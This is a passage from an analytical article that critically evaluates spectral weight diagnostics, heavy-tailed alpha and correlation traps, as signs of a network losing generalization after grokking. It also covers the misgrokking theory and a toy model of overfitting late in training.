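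The formula is approximate because it treats the eigenvalues as independent draws from a power law, although the eigenvalues of one matrix are correlated. It also ignores the uncertainty from choosing λ_min. A single value slightly above or below the threshold of 2 therefore can't reliably classify a layer, but a trend across many checkpoints can still be informative.

### What the theory claims for each range

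Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney set out the theory behind alpha, called heavy-tailed self-regularization or HTSR, in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which appeared in a journal in 2021. Its central idea is that training builds correlations into a layer's weights, and that these correlations appear as a heavy tail. Later papers by Martin and his co-authors interpret alpha as follows:

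| Alpha | Name in the theory | Claim about the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Above about 5 or 6 | Random-like to weakly heavy-tailed | It has learned little structure |
| 2 to about 5 or 6 | Heavy-tailed, or fat-tailed | It is well trained, and a lower alpha tends to be better |
| 2 | Ideal | It has learned as much as it can without overfitting |
| Below 2 | Very heavy-tailed | It may be overfitting |

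The evidence for these claims is mainly a pattern across existing models. Martin and Hinrichs report that alpha lies between 2 and 6 in 80% to 90% of the layers of large, well-trained networks, and that it is rarely below 2 in the best-performing public ones. They also cite studies in which an average over layers predicted which models would be more accurate. Such an average measures the quality of a whole network only if each layer contributes to it separately, which Martin and Hinrichs acknowledge is a convenient assumption.

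The boundaries in the table come from an analogy with a different kind of random matrix. Its entries are independent, but some are enormous, because the probability of an entry of size w falls only as w^(−(μ+1)) for some exponent μ. In the limit of infinite size, the eigenvalues of such a matrix follow a power law with

alpha = μ/2 + 1

At μ = 2 this gives an alpha of 2. At μ = 4 it gives 3, but Martin and Hinrichs place the corresponding boundary at 6 because fitted values are higher in matrices of realistic size. The upper boundary is therefore a practical rule that depends on a layer's size and shape. Martin and Hinrichs also warn that values above 6 carry little information, since such a light tail leaves very few eigenvalues to fit.

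Martin and Hinrichs stress that, unlike in this analogy, individual trained weights have a fairly ordinary distribution, and the spectrum's heavy tail comes from how the weights are arranged. They use the analogy because nobody knows what spectrum a strongly correlated layer should have.

### Why 2 is special

The variance of a power law is infinite when alpha is below 3, and the mean becomes infinite at 2. Martin and Hinrichs call 2 a critical value but explain it by the variance of the eigenvalues, which they say is infinite when alpha is below 2.

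This correction arguably makes the boundary more natural. The mean eigenvalue equals the average squared weight, which in the analogous random matrix becomes infinite at the same point, μ = 2. A real layer's weights are finite, but the boundary still marks a change in how its total squared weight is distributed. When alpha is 2, the eigenvalues between 1 and 2 contribute about as much to that total as those between 2 and 4, or between 4 and 8. When alpha is below 2, the few largest eigenvalues contribute most of it. This change doesn't by itself explain why test accuracy should fall.

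SETOL, short for "semi-empirical theory of learning", tries to explain how a layer's weight spectrum relates to generalization. It builds on an older model in which a "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher". In SETOL, the teacher is the trained layer itself, and the students are random matrices whose eigenvalues have the same general distribution. The layer's quality depends on how much a typical student overlaps with the teacher. Martin and Hinrichs also assume that only the directions of the layer's largest eigenvalues matter for generalization.

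To calculate the average over students in this smaller space, they impose a further condition. The eigenvalues kept must multiply to 1, which is the same as

Σ ln λᵢ = 0

This means that the layer, restricted to those directions, preserves volume. Martin and Hinrichs compare the step to the renormalization group, a physics method for replacing a complicated system with a simpler one that behaves the same at large scales. They report that both the assumption and the condition hold best in practice when alpha is at or slightly above 2, and they propose that a layer is ideal when alpha is 2 and the condition holds.

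The product condition depends on the overall scale of the weights, while alpha does not. The eigenvalues 1, 2, 4 and 8 multiply to 64, but dividing each by 2.83 brings the product to 1 and leaves alpha at 1.96. Any set of eigenvalues can be rescaled to meet the condition, so agreement with alpha = 2 is evidence for the theory only if a separate rule fixes the scale in advance. Martin and Hinrichs note that the condition requires choosing an appropriate normalization of W.

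Some parts of the framework are better established than others. The Marchenko–Pastur edges are a mathematical result, and so is the formula for alpha if the tail is a power law. SETOL's expression for the quality of a layer is also derived, but the derivation assumes that results for very large layers approximately hold for real ones, that the tail contains the part of the layer that generalizes, and that the product condition applies. To get from that expression to alpha, Martin and Hinrichs must also choose a mathematical model of the tail and make "empirically motivated approximations". The values of alpha, λ_min and σ for a layer are fitted to its eigenvalues. The special role of alpha = 2 rests mostly on observation, with support from the analogy with random matrices and from the product condition.

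Prakash and Martin caution that an alpha near 2 doesn't guarantee good generalization, and that some very well-trained models have layers with a much larger alpha, which nobody yet fully understands.

### Counting correlation traps

The second measurement deliberately destroys the arrangement of the weights that produces the heavy tail. Prakash and Martin describe it as a procedure in five steps:

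1. Take the weight matrix of one layer from a saved checkpoint.
2. Shuffle its entries at random, so that every weight keeps its value but moves to a random position.
3. Compute the eigenvalues of the shuffled matrix.
4. Fit the Marchenko–Pastur law to the bulk of them, which gives a value for σ and an upper edge.
5. Count the eigenvalues that lie beyond the edge by more than the Tracy–Widom fluctuations. Each of these is a correlation trap.

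If the weights are reasonably similar in size and average about zero, the shuffled matrix should behave like a random one and have no traps. This holds even for a layer with a very heavy tail, as long as the tail comes from correlations between the weights. The name is a little misleading, because shuffling removes those correlations, so a trap depends only on the weights' values.

The shuffle is random, so the count can change from one shuffle to the next. Prakash and Martin report that repeated shuffles changed it only slightly, and that collapsed networks always remained clearly different from earlier checkpoints. They also compare all the shuffled eigenvalues with the fitted law, using the same Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance as for alpha.

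### How one large weight can cause a trap

Prakash and Martin prove that a single large enough weight causes a trap by itself. The proof uses the standard fact that vᵀXv is at most the largest eigenvalue of X for any unit vector v.

Let a be the largest weight in the layer, ignoring its sign. After the shuffle, it sits somewhere in the matrix, say in column c. Choose v to be the direction that picks out this column, with a 1 in position c and zeros elsewhere. Then vᵀXv is the sum of the squared weights in the column, divided by N. The other squared weights can't be negative, so

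largest eigenvalue ≥ a²/N

This holds wherever the shuffle puts the weight. If a²/N is greater than the upper edge λ₊, the shuffled matrix must have an eigenvalue beyond the edge. Prakash and Martin state the theorem for matrices that grow without limit, but the inequality holds for a matrix of any size.

We can apply the theorem to the extreme first-layer weight in the collapsed MNIST network, −14.78, and to a second-layer weight of −4.68 that Prakash and Martin also report. To compare these with the edges, we need σ, the spread of the other weights. Prakash and Martin don't report it for the collapsed network in the original units. Their fitted values of σ are close to 1 even before grokking, so they evidently come from rescaled matrices. But we can calculate the initial spread. The default initialization draws weights uniformly between −1/√k and 1/√k, where k is the number of inputs to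 the layer, and Prakash and Martin multiplied them by 8, so the initial spread was 8/√(3k). The following comparison assumes that most weights still had this spread at the collapse.

| | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 200 × 784 | 200 × 200 |
| N | 784 | 200 |
| Q | 3.92 | 1 |
| Upper edge as a multiple of σ² | 2.27 | 4 |
| Assumed σ | 0.165 | 0.327 |
| Upper edge | 0.062 | 0.43 |
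| Extreme weight a | −14.78 | −4.68 |
| a²/N | 0.279 | 0.11 |
| Does the theorem guarantee a trap? | Yes | No |

In the first layer, the single weight contributes more than four times the amount needed to pass the edge, but in the second it contributes only about a quarter of the amount needed there.

Both answers hold even if the assumed spread, σ, is somewhat wrong. The first would change only if σ had more than doubled during training, and the second only if σ had fallen to about half. The overall size of the weights grew in this run, so the first answer is less secure than the second. But if the growth came mainly from a few extreme weights, the spread of the others may have changed little.

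The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it leaves out the other weights in the column, which on average add about σ² to the total. The first layer of the collapsed network also had a weight of 5.67, for which a²/N is 0.041, below the edge of 0.062. Adding 0.027 for the rest of the column brings the total to 0.068, above the edge. So this weight could also cause a trap, although the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

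For the weight of −4.68, the same addition gives about 0.22, only half the edge of 0.43. A more exact test is the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition, the point at which one strong component first pushes an eigenvalue out of the random bulk. For a single weight in a square layer, this point is σ√N, which is 4.62 here. The weight's magnitude is just past that, but the resulting eigenvalue would exceed the edge by only about 0.02%, far too little to stand out from normal fluctuations. Prakash and Martin equate the transition with the condition in their theorem, which would put it at a weight of 9.24, but their condition is stricter than necessary.

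Prakash and Martin report a trap in the second layer after the collapse. If the spread of that layer's weights was close to the assumed value, something other than this one weight must have caused the trap.

### Other ways a trap can form

Prakash and Martin find that the cause in practice is more often a small group of large or moderately large weights, which together produce an outlying eigenvalue, than a single huge weight. After a shuffle, the weights in such a group reinforce each other mainly when they land in the same row or column. If a layer has 20 large weights and 200 columns, at least two of those weights will share a column in about 60% of shuffles. A trap that depends on weights landing together should come and go between shuffles, while one caused by a sufficiently large single weight should appear every time, so repeating the shuffle many times could help to separate the two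 causes.

A trap can also form without any unusually large weights if the average weight in the layer moves away from zero. In the extreme case where every weight is 1, shuffling doesn't change the matrix, so its eigenvalue of 200 survives. A much smaller shift is enough to form a trap. If the average weight is m, the direction that gives equal importance to every column has a value of about Mm² + σ², which is again a lower limit on the largest eigenvalue. In the second MNIST layer, with the assumed spread of 0.327, this limit passes the edge once m is greater than about 0.04.

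In their February 2026 paper, Prakash and Martin connect traps with a large shift in the average weight, but the weight of −14.78 changes the average of the first layer's 156,800 weights by only about 0.0001. Large individual weights and a shifted average are therefore separate causes of traps. With a large weight, the trap's eigenvector is concentrated on one or a few columns, while with a shifted average it is spread over nearly all of them. Prakash and Martin describe both types, and they found that a trap's concentration only weakly indicated whether it harmed test accuracy.

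## Do the spectral measurements detect lost generalization?

A useful warning sign should change when a network stops generalizing and stay much the same when it doesn't. Prakash and Martin report that alpha changed in their collapses on both MNIST and modular addition, but in opposite directions.

### Alpha before and after the collapse

| Network | Before grokking | At or near peak test accuracy | After the collapse |
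|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, first layer | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| MNIST, second layer | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| MNIST, mean of both layers | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| MNIST with a multiplier of 4, mean of both layers | 6.36 | 2.68 | 1.36 |
| Modular addition, mean of eight layers | 4.10 | 2.02 | 3.89 |

On MNIST, alpha fell throughout training and ended well below 2, the value under which the theory predicts overfitting. The run with a multiplier of 4 followed the same pattern. With a weight decay of 0.01, alpha levelled off near 2 and test accuracy stayed near its peak. These runs agree well with the predicted link between low alpha and overfitting.

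The measurements agree less well with the claim that an alpha of 2 is ideal. At peak test accuracy, the mean alpha was 2.9 and the first layer's was 3.6, so the mean must have passed through 2 after the peak. Prakash and Martin acknowledge that alpha reached 2 only late, which they attribute to the small training set. They say correlation traps had emerged by then and were already reducing test accuracy. They may be right, but this network's test accuracy still peaked while its mean alpha was well above 2.

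On modular addition, mean alpha was almost exactly 2 near peak accuracy. It then rose to 3.89, close to its value of 4.10 before grokking. This difference of 0.21 is much smaller than the variation between layers within each phase (standard deviations of 0.68 and 0.83), so alpha couldn't distinguish the collapsed network from one that hadn't yet grokked. Both had perfect training accuracy, and alpha was supposed to tell them apart.

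The alphas of individual layers are a bigger problem for the threshold. Near peak accuracy, four of the eight layers had an alpha below 2. One of them, at 1.92, is too close to 2 to be strong evidence, but the other three were between 1.56 and 1.71. After the collapse, no layer was below 3.17. Prakash and Martin write that selected layers fell below 2 in the collapsed network, but their table lists none.

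They offer two explanations. The first is that the power law in this network extends over whole spectra and not just their tails, so they regard nearly all the layers as strongly overfitted in every phase. The second is that traps distort the fit, which may make the values after the collapse unreliable. The second explanation is plausible. If the first is right, "overfitted" in this sense doesn't imply poor generalization, because the network answered about 97% of test pairs correctly while its layers were supposedly overfitted.

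### How the claim changed

In June 2025, when they had only the MNIST network, Prakash and Martin wrote that the collapse is "invariably heralded" by an alpha below 2 and by correlation traps. They presented alpha as the main measurement and the only one that distinguished all three phases. They also wrote that alpha's fall below 2 "directly precedes and coincides with" the drop in test accuracy.

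By February 2026, Prakash and Martin had added modular addition and made traps the primary signal and alpha a secondary one. They described alpha on MNIST as falling below 2 just after the drop in accuracy, although the table of alpha values had not changed since June. Elsewhere in the February paper, they still called alpha an early warning.

They also widened the criterion from a fall below 2 to any clear departure from 2. They interpret a fall as a sign of overfitting and a rise as a sign of catastrophic forgetting. But alpha is also far from 2 before grokking, so the wider criterion can't identify a collapse without a second measurement.

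The May 2026 paper contains no alpha values and relies on traps. Prakash and Martin now accept that some traps are harmless, and they don't claim that every form of overfitting produces traps.

Revising a claim after a second experiment is good practice, and the later versions fit the data better. But Prakash and Martin fitted each new version to largely the same runs they present as evidence for it, so only new runs can test the current version.

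### Trap counts

| Network | Before grokking | At or near peak test accuracy | After the collapse, or at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, wd = 0, first layer | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| MNIST, wd = 0, second layer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST, wd = 0.01, first layer | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| MNIST, wd = 0.01, second layer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST with a multiplier of 4, mean of three layers | 0 | 0 | 4.56 |
| Modular addition, mean of eight layers | 0 | 0 | 4.88 |

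In one table of the June 2025 paper, Prakash and Martin list one trap rather than zero in each MNIST layer at peak accuracy when training without weight decay. The table is probably wrong, because the text beside it, a separate analysis of the first layer and both later papers all give zero.

Traps separate the phases better than alpha does. The number of traps rose from zero in both tasks, and in modular addition every layer had three to seven after the collapse. Prakash and Martin report the same pattern in the language model that combines facts, but they plot those counts without giving the numbers.

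But the phases also differ in length of training. Each network had trained longest when its traps appeared, so long training might cause traps whether or not a network stops generalizing. Only the MNIST run with weight decay helps to separate the two explanations. It trained for as long as the main run and kept nearly all of its accuracy, but still developed traps. Its second layer ended with one trap, the same number as in the network that collapsed.

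Weight decay reduced both the number of traps in the first layer, from 7.5 to 2, and the loss of accuracy. Prakash and Martin conclude that the number of traps reflects how severe the loss is. But the count of 7.5 has a spread of 5.6, so it isn't clearly different from 2, and two training conditions are too few to establish such a relationship. Test accuracy did dip slightly with weight decay, so the traps found there may not be false alarms, but then we can't tell from a trap whether the loss is large or trivial.

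The last layer's average of 5.5 traps in the run with a multiplier of 4 also looks doubtful. That layer has only ten eigenvalues, too few for a dependable Marchenko–Pastur fit, and on average more than half of them were counted as outliers from a bulk formed by the rest.

### Comparison with other measurements

Prakash and Martin compared alpha and traps with four other measurements on MNIST. These were the weight norm (the overall size of the weights) and three measures that Golechha had proposed for tracking grokking.

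| Measurement | What it measures | During the collapse | Why Prakash and Martin reject it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | The square root of the sum of all squared weights | Keeps rising | It also rises during grokking |
| Activation sparsity | The share of units whose output is below a chosen threshold | Keeps rising, after a slight dip near peak accuracy | It also rises before grokking, and a similar bend appears with weight decay, when accuracy stays high |
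| Absolute weight entropy | −Σ\|w\| ln\|w\| over all weights w | Falls sharply | Golechha linked a sharp fall to better generalization |
| Approximate local circuit complexity | How much the output changes when 10% of the weights are set to zero | Stays low, with some noise at the end | A low value was supposed to indicate a stable general solution |

Activation sparsity and circuit complexity are both measured on training examples. The network answers all of these correctly throughout the collapse, which may be why neither measure shows it clearly.

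Weight entropy does respond to the collapse. A weight adds most to the entropy when its size is about 0.37, and a weight larger than 1 subtracts from it, so strong weight growth lowers the total. Prakash and Martin reject this measure because the same change would indicate both a gain and a loss of generalization. By that standard, alpha has a similar problem, since it fell in one collapse and rose in the other.

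Prakash and Martin argue that alpha has an advantage over activation sparsity because its threshold of 2 comes from theory, whereas a sparsity threshold would have to come from the data. The layers of the modular addition network weaken that argument. They didn't report the four rival measurements for modular addition, so the comparison covers only the task on which alpha did well.

### Do traps only register large weights?

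A single large enough weight can cause a trap, so counting traps may be just a complicated way to detect that some weights have grown.

Prakash and Martin used the MNIST experiment with a multiplier of 4 to test whether traps merely follow the overall size of the weights. They conclude that the weight norm alone doesn't distinguish the phases. It doesn't separate the first two phases well, but it was much higher on average during the collapse than in either of them, so it distinguishes the collapse too.

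It is unclear whether this control was a new training run or a rescaling of saved networks, and neither would settle the question. Rescaling saved networks can't change the trap count, because multiplying every weight in a layer by the same factor multiplies the eigenvalues and the Marchenko–Pastur edge by the same amount. If the control was a new training run, it repeated the original pattern from a different starting point, but the norm and the trap count still rose together.

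The main MNIST run is better evidence that traps don't just reflect the weight norm, because its norm grew throughout training but its layers probably had no traps at a million steps. Traps could still just reflect how large the largest weights are relative to the others.

Prakash and Martin argue against examining the largest weights directly. They say that any threshold would be arbitrary and would depend on the network's scale and architecture, and that the histogram of weights has no consistent shape to fit. But their theorem provides a threshold that adjusts for a layer's dimensions and the spread of its weights. Researchers could divide each layer's largest weight by that threshold. If the result tracked test accuracy as well as the trap count does, the shuffling would add little.

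Traps might be useful even then, because a few extreme weights could themselves be damaging the network. But the explanation would be simpler than Prakash and Martin's, and a user could check for extreme weights without fitting a random-matrix law.

### A test for harmful traps

Some traps affect a network's answers and others don't. Prakash and Martin propose a way to tell them apart without any training or test data:

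1. Make a copy of the network in which a random vector replaces the trap.
2. Give both networks the same random inputs. For MNIST these are noise images, and for the other two tasks they are random sequences of input symbols.
3. Turn each network's outputs into probabilities and measure how far the two sets of probabilities differ.
4. Average the difference over all the inputs.

The measure of difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p and q are the two sets of probabilities and m is their average, then

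JS(p, q) = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m)

The divergence is zero when the two networks agree exactly, and reaches its maximum of ln 2, about 0.69, when they never give any probability to the same answer. For example, if there are two possible answers, and the original network gives them 90% and 10% while the altered copy gives them 50% each, the divergence is about 0.10.

Prakash and Martin applied the test to three collapsed checkpoints each for MNIST and modular addition, and to one layer of the language model. They compared the scores with the change in test error after replacing each trap. Within a network, replacing traps with scores near zero had little effect on test error, and higher scores went with larger changes. They show this in plots but don't give a correlation or a count of errors.

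The score can't show whether a trap hurts or helps. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric, so in the example it would also be 0.10 if the original network had given the answers 50% each and the copy 90% and 10%. Prakash and Martin call a trap "harmful" if replacing it changes test accuracy in either direction, but "influential" would be more accurate, because these traps include ones that the network relies on. In most cases where replacement had a clear effect, it lowered accuracy.

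A change that strongly alters a network's outputs on random inputs will probably alter them on real inputs too, so we would expect the test to succeed at least partly. A useful control would be to replace equally strong directions that are not traps. If those gave similar scores and similar changes in accuracy, the test would not distinguish traps from other influential directions.

The scores also have no common scale, as Prakash and Martin acknowledge. Part of the reason is that they trained the MNIST network to output 1 for the right digit and 0 for the others. Turning those ten numbers into probabilities gives the chosen digit only about 23%, so two such outputs that choose different digits have a divergence of only about 0.035. A user with an unfamiliar model can therefore rank its traps but can't tell from a score alone whether the model has a problem.

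### How the fit and the matrix shape affect alpha

Alpha has a clear meaning only if the tail of the spectrum follows a power law. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022) tested this on trained image classifiers. In a true power law, the exponent should be about the same throughout the tail. Three of the four layers examined in detail had no region where the exponent was stable. In the fourth, from the large network VGG19, the exponent changed along the tail, corresponding to an alpha of about 2 in one part and about 3 in the other. The layer could therefore look ideal or merely acceptable, depending on the range used for the fit.

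Formal tests gave a similar result, with a power law remaining statistically acceptable in only two of eight cases. The paper concludes that a fitted exponent is a "heuristic tool" for comparing spectra, not a genuine property of the tail.

The theory behind alpha also allows power laws with a cut-off at the top, and one of these fitted the VGG19 layer better. An automatic rule for choosing the range also makes alpha repeatable, so it can be informative even if the underlying curve is only roughly a power law. These points give some reason to trust the trend on MNIST, where alpha changed a great deal, but they don't justify a sharp boundary at 2, because the mathematical reasons for treating 2 as special apply only to genuine power laws.

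Alpha also depends on the shape of the weight matrix. Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias*, measured alpha in two untrained image classifiers with random weights and found much higher values in some layers than in others. Widening the network made the last layer's matrix more elongated, and that layer's alpha increased. The random part of the spectrum is narrower in an elongated matrix, so the tail looks lighter.

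Hu and colleagues correct for this by cutting every matrix into overlapping blocks of the same proportions, pooling the blocks' eigenvalues and fitting alpha to the pool. With this method, the untrained layers had nearly equal alphas.

The first MNIST layer is elongated and the second is square, so the bias may account for part of the gap between 3.6 and 2.3 at peak accuracy. Correcting for it could bring the first layer's value closer to the supposed ideal of 2, which would help the theory. But a layer's shape doesn't change during training, so the bias alone can't explain why the first layer's value fell from 3.6 to 0.9. Prakash and Martin also used a different fitting method from Hu and colleagues, so the bias in their measurements may be a different size.

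### Detection and prediction

The tables for the main MNIST run compare checkpoints at about 100,000, one million and ten million steps, which are too far apart to show whether the spectral measurements or test accuracy changed first. If the measurements changed only after test accuracy fell, they could detect a collapse but not predict it.

In the May paper, Prakash and Martin describe traps as arising "at the onset" of the decline, which means at about the same time. They also plot a prominent trap in the second MNIST layer "right before collapse". This would be the best evidence of an early warning, but they don't give the network's test accuracy at that checkpoint. In the June 2025 version of the same plot, they date the checkpoint to more than about a million steps. Accuracy peaked near one million, so it may already have been falling.

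In the language model, traps appeared around when the test loss reached its minimum. Test loss can start to rise before accuracy falls, so traps might precede the fall in accuracy. Anyone with test data could get a similar warning from the test loss.

To test properly whether the measurements predict collapse, researchers would have to fix a rule in advance, such as raising an alarm at the first trap that appears in repeated shuffles. They could then train many networks, including some that never collapse, and record how often the alarm was right and how many steps before the collapse it came.

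Prakash and Martin have a good reply to part of this objection. People who download a model often have its weights but not its training data or earlier checkpoints, so detecting a problem from the weights alone would be valuable even without advance warning. But its value depends on how often traps appear in healthy models. If 5% of released models were seriously overfitted and all of them had traps, and 20% of the healthy models had traps too, only about one in five models with traps would be overfitted. These percentages are invented for illustration, and we can't estimate the real ones from three small experiments.

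### Alpha as a guide to model quality elsewhere

Studies of other networks offer some support for alpha. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) describes power-law exponents of weight spectra as "strongly predictive of model performance" and cites three earlier studies. Michael Mahoney, who developed the theory with Martin, co-wrote all three, and Martin co-wrote two of them, so they aren't independent tests. Martin also develops WeightWatcher, the software that measures alpha and traps.

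Hu and colleagues provide somewhat more independent evidence, although one of them has also published with Martin and Mahoney. They used alpha to decide how many weights to delete from each layer of LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta. Deleting weights makes a model smaller, and their rule deletes more from layers with a higher alpha, which the theory regards as less well trained. They measured average accuracy on seven tasks, using a deletion method called Wanda:

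| Share of weights deleted | Same share in every layer | Shares set by alpha | Shares set by alpha, corrected for shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 36.50% | 43.67% | 44.26% |
| 80% | 35.72% | 34.06% | 35.76% |

At 70%, using alpha improved accuracy by about seven percentage points, so alpha contained useful information about the layers. At 80%, ordinary alpha made the result slightly worse and the corrected version made almost no difference.

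Another experiment used alpha to set each layer's learning rate in four image classifiers. Correcting alpha for shape raised average test accuracy by 0.14 to 0.32 percentage points. The gains were small but appeared in all four networks.

Such experiments test whether alpha can rank the layers of one model, not whether a layer with an alpha below 2 has lost its ability to generalize. Hu and colleagues treat a lower average alpha as a sign of better training and set no warning threshold at 2.

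*Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* also gives a reason not to judge a network by one layer's spectrum. In one network, training hardly moved the weights, and the second layer's spectrum stayed almost exactly as the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts for random weights. That network still reached a test accuracy of 50.4%, compared with 55.2% for the same architecture trained normally. Resetting the second layer to its initial weights reduced accuracy to 42.3%, so the layer had learned something useful that was barely visible in its spectrum.

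### Readings from gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b

Prakash and Martin also applied both measurements to gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two language models whose weights OpenAI released in August 2025. In February 2026, they reported that both models had unusually many layers with an alpha below 2. In May, they plotted the number of traps in each layer and suggested that the large total may indicate harmful overfitting.

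Neither paper measures a loss of generalization in these models. Prakash and Martin had no earlier checkpoints to compare, and they report no test on which either model does worse than it once did or than its training performance would suggest. Both models' spectra are unusual by the standards of the theory, but this doesn't show that anything is wrong with either model.

Both kinds of reading also occurred in small networks that generalized well. Half the layers of the modular addition network had an alpha below 2 near its peak test accuracy, and the MNIST network with weight decay had traps while its accuracy remained close to the peak. A large language model could therefore have many such layers and still generalize well.

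Prakash and Martin partly agree. They call the gpt-oss results "screening evidence only" and warn against using trap counts as universal scores of quality or safety. The evidence supports this warning much better than it supports their suggestion, in the same part of the paper, that regulators could use traps as an unbiased way to gauge a model's safety without access to its data.

They don't report running their Jensen–Shannon test on either model, although it needs only the weights and random inputs. The test would show whether the traps influence the models' outputs. To find out whether that influence is harmful, researchers would also have to replace the influential traps and measure performance on tasks the models hadn't seen in training.

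## Why longer training on the same data could destroy generalization

Weight measurements can show that a network has changed, but not why more training on the same data would make it worse. Prakash and Martin's MNIST network classified every training image correctly well before its test accuracy peaked, yet its weights kept changing for another nine million steps.

Longer training could destroy generalization for several reasons. Training may favor one kind of solution early and another kind late. A network may learn the real pattern in its data quickly and the noise slowly. Or the optimizer may push the weights away from a solution that generalizes, for reasons that have little to do with the data.

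### A solution that changes late in training

In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) proved that a network can fit its training data with one kind of solution, keep it for a long time and then switch abruptly to another. Their proof covers networks that start with large weights and train with a small weight decay.

At first, such a network behaves like a kernel model, which combines fixed features instead of learning new ones. Here the features are the gradients of the network's output at its initial weights. Many combinations of them classify the training examples correctly, and training approaches the one with the largest margin, which is the distance between the class boundary and the nearest training example.

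Large weights make this possible. In a network with L layers and no bias terms, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^L. When the weights are large, a tiny change in their direction therefore changes the output a lot, and the network can fit its training data while its features stay almost the same. Meanwhile, weight decay shrinks the weights. After a time t, measured as the number of steps times the learning rate, the initial factor s has shrunk to about s × e^(−wd × t). It reaches 1 at

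t = ln(s) / wd

Around this time, tiny changes are no longer enough, and the features begin to change. The network moves towards a maximum-margin solution for all its weights together, meaning the smallest weights that classify every training example with a given margin. With squared error, it instead moves towards the smallest weights that fit the training targets exactly.

The theorem bounds how long this switch takes. For any constant c between 0 and 1, the network still matches the kernel solution at time (1 − c) ln(s)/wd. By time (1 + c) ln(s)/wd, it is close to a point that meets the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, which are necessary for the best solution but don't guarantee it. Both results hold in the limit of very large s, with wd shrinking as a power of s. Wei Hu's slides on the result, *Toward Demystifying Grokking*, use 0.999 and 1.001 as the two factors, so the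 switch takes very little time compared with the wait before it.

The proof assumes infinitely small training steps, an initial output of zero, and initial features that can fit the training data. It also assumes that the output changes smoothly with the weights, which excludes ReLU networks such as Prakash and Martin's.

The formula for the switching time has the same form as Liu and colleagues' estimate of the delay before grokking. For moderate values of s, it is only a rough guide. In one experiment, Lyu and colleagues trained a model to fill in a 97 × 97 multiplication table from 5% of its entries, with s = 10, a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001. The formula gives about 230,000 steps, but the switch came after roughly a million.

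### Misgrokking

Nothing in the theorem implies that the late solution generalizes better, and Lyu and colleagues built an example in which it generalizes worse. They used a very simple network that gives each input x_k the weight

w_k = u_k² − v_k²

and answers according to the sign of the weighted sum. Training adjusts u_k and v_k, which all start at the same large value.

Small changes to u_k and v_k change w_k almost in proportion. The early solution is therefore the ordinary maximum-margin classifier, which keeps the sum of the squared w_k small and tends to spread its weight over many inputs. Later, weight decay penalizes u_k² + v_k². For a given w_k, this penalty is smallest when either u_k or v_k is zero, and it then equals |w_k|. Keeping the sum of the |w_k| small favors solutions that use only a few inputs.

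Suppose the true rule adds up four inputs and answers "yes" if the total is positive, and the only training example is (1.3, 0.9, 1.0, 0.8). The early solution weights the inputs in proportion to these four values, which is close to the true rule. The late solution puts all its weight on the first input, because it is the largest. For a new example (−0.2, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2), the early solution gets a weighted sum of 2.59 and correctly answers "yes", while the late solution uses only the −0.2 and answers "no".

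Lyu and colleagues tested both cases. When the answer depended on only 3 of 100,000 inputs, the late bias toward using few inputs suited the task, and the network grokked with 256 training examples. To produce misgrokking, they trained on 32 examples from two classes separated by a wide gap along a random direction. A random direction usually involves many inputs, so the early solution suited this task. Test accuracy reached 100%, then suddenly dropped to nearly 50%, the accuracy of random guessing.

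### Does misgrokking fit the reported collapses?

The MNIST results are the opposite of what this theorem predicts. The network that lost much of its accuracy was trained without weight decay, and the switching time is infinite when wd = 0.

The theorem doesn't fit the run with a weight decay of 0.01 any better. With s = 8 and a learning rate of 0.0005, the formula predicts the switch at about 420,000 steps. Even if that estimate were too low by a factor of four, as it was for the multiplication table, the switch would have happened within the first two million of the ten million steps. If the late solution were worse, accuracy should have fallen sharply, but it only dipped slightly.

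On modular addition, longer training appears to improve generalization rather than destroy it. Lyu and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on 40% of the pairs modulo 97, using plain gradient descent and a weight decay of 0.0001. The network grokked, and larger initial weights or weaker weight decay delayed the jump in test accuracy. They also report that without weight decay, the network eventually generalized perfectly, though without a sharp jump. A much longer run could still end differently.

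Late preferences can also arise without weight decay. Lyu and colleagues mention that gradient descent tends to increase the margin and to reduce sharpness, which is how steeply the loss rises around a solution. Margin growth depends on a loss that keeps falling as the outputs grow, so it can't explain the MNIST run, which used squared error with fixed targets. A slow move towards less sharp solutions might explain the gradual decline in that run, but nobody has shown that less sharp solutions generalize worse on this task.

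### Learning the signal before the noise

Test accuracy can also fall without any change in what training favors. One example is a linear model with two uncorrelated inputs, where the target is the first input plus random noise and the second input is irrelevant. The first input has a variance of 1, and the second has a variance of 0.01.

Suppose that the best fit to a small training set gives the first input its correct weight of 1 but, because of the noise, gives the second a weight of 5 instead of 0. An error this large is more likely for the second input because the typical error of a fitted weight is inversely proportional to the square root of the input's variance, which makes it ten times as large for the second input as for the first.

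Under gradient descent with very small steps, each weight approaches its fitted value at a rate equal to the variance of its input. Starting from zero, the weights are

w₁ = 1 − e^(−t) and w₂ = 5(1 − e^(−0.01t))

New examples have the same variances, so an input's contribution to the test error is its variance times the squared error of its weight. Apart from the noise that no model can predict, the test error is

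e^(−2t) + 0.25(1 − e^(−0.01t))²

| Time t | w₁ | w₂ | Training error above its minimum | Test error above the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.0006 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 3.16 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 4.97 | 0.00001 | 0.25 |

The model is almost perfect at time 5 and much worse at time 500, although its training error falls throughout. It keeps the correct weight on the first input and gets worse only because of its weight on the irrelevant input.

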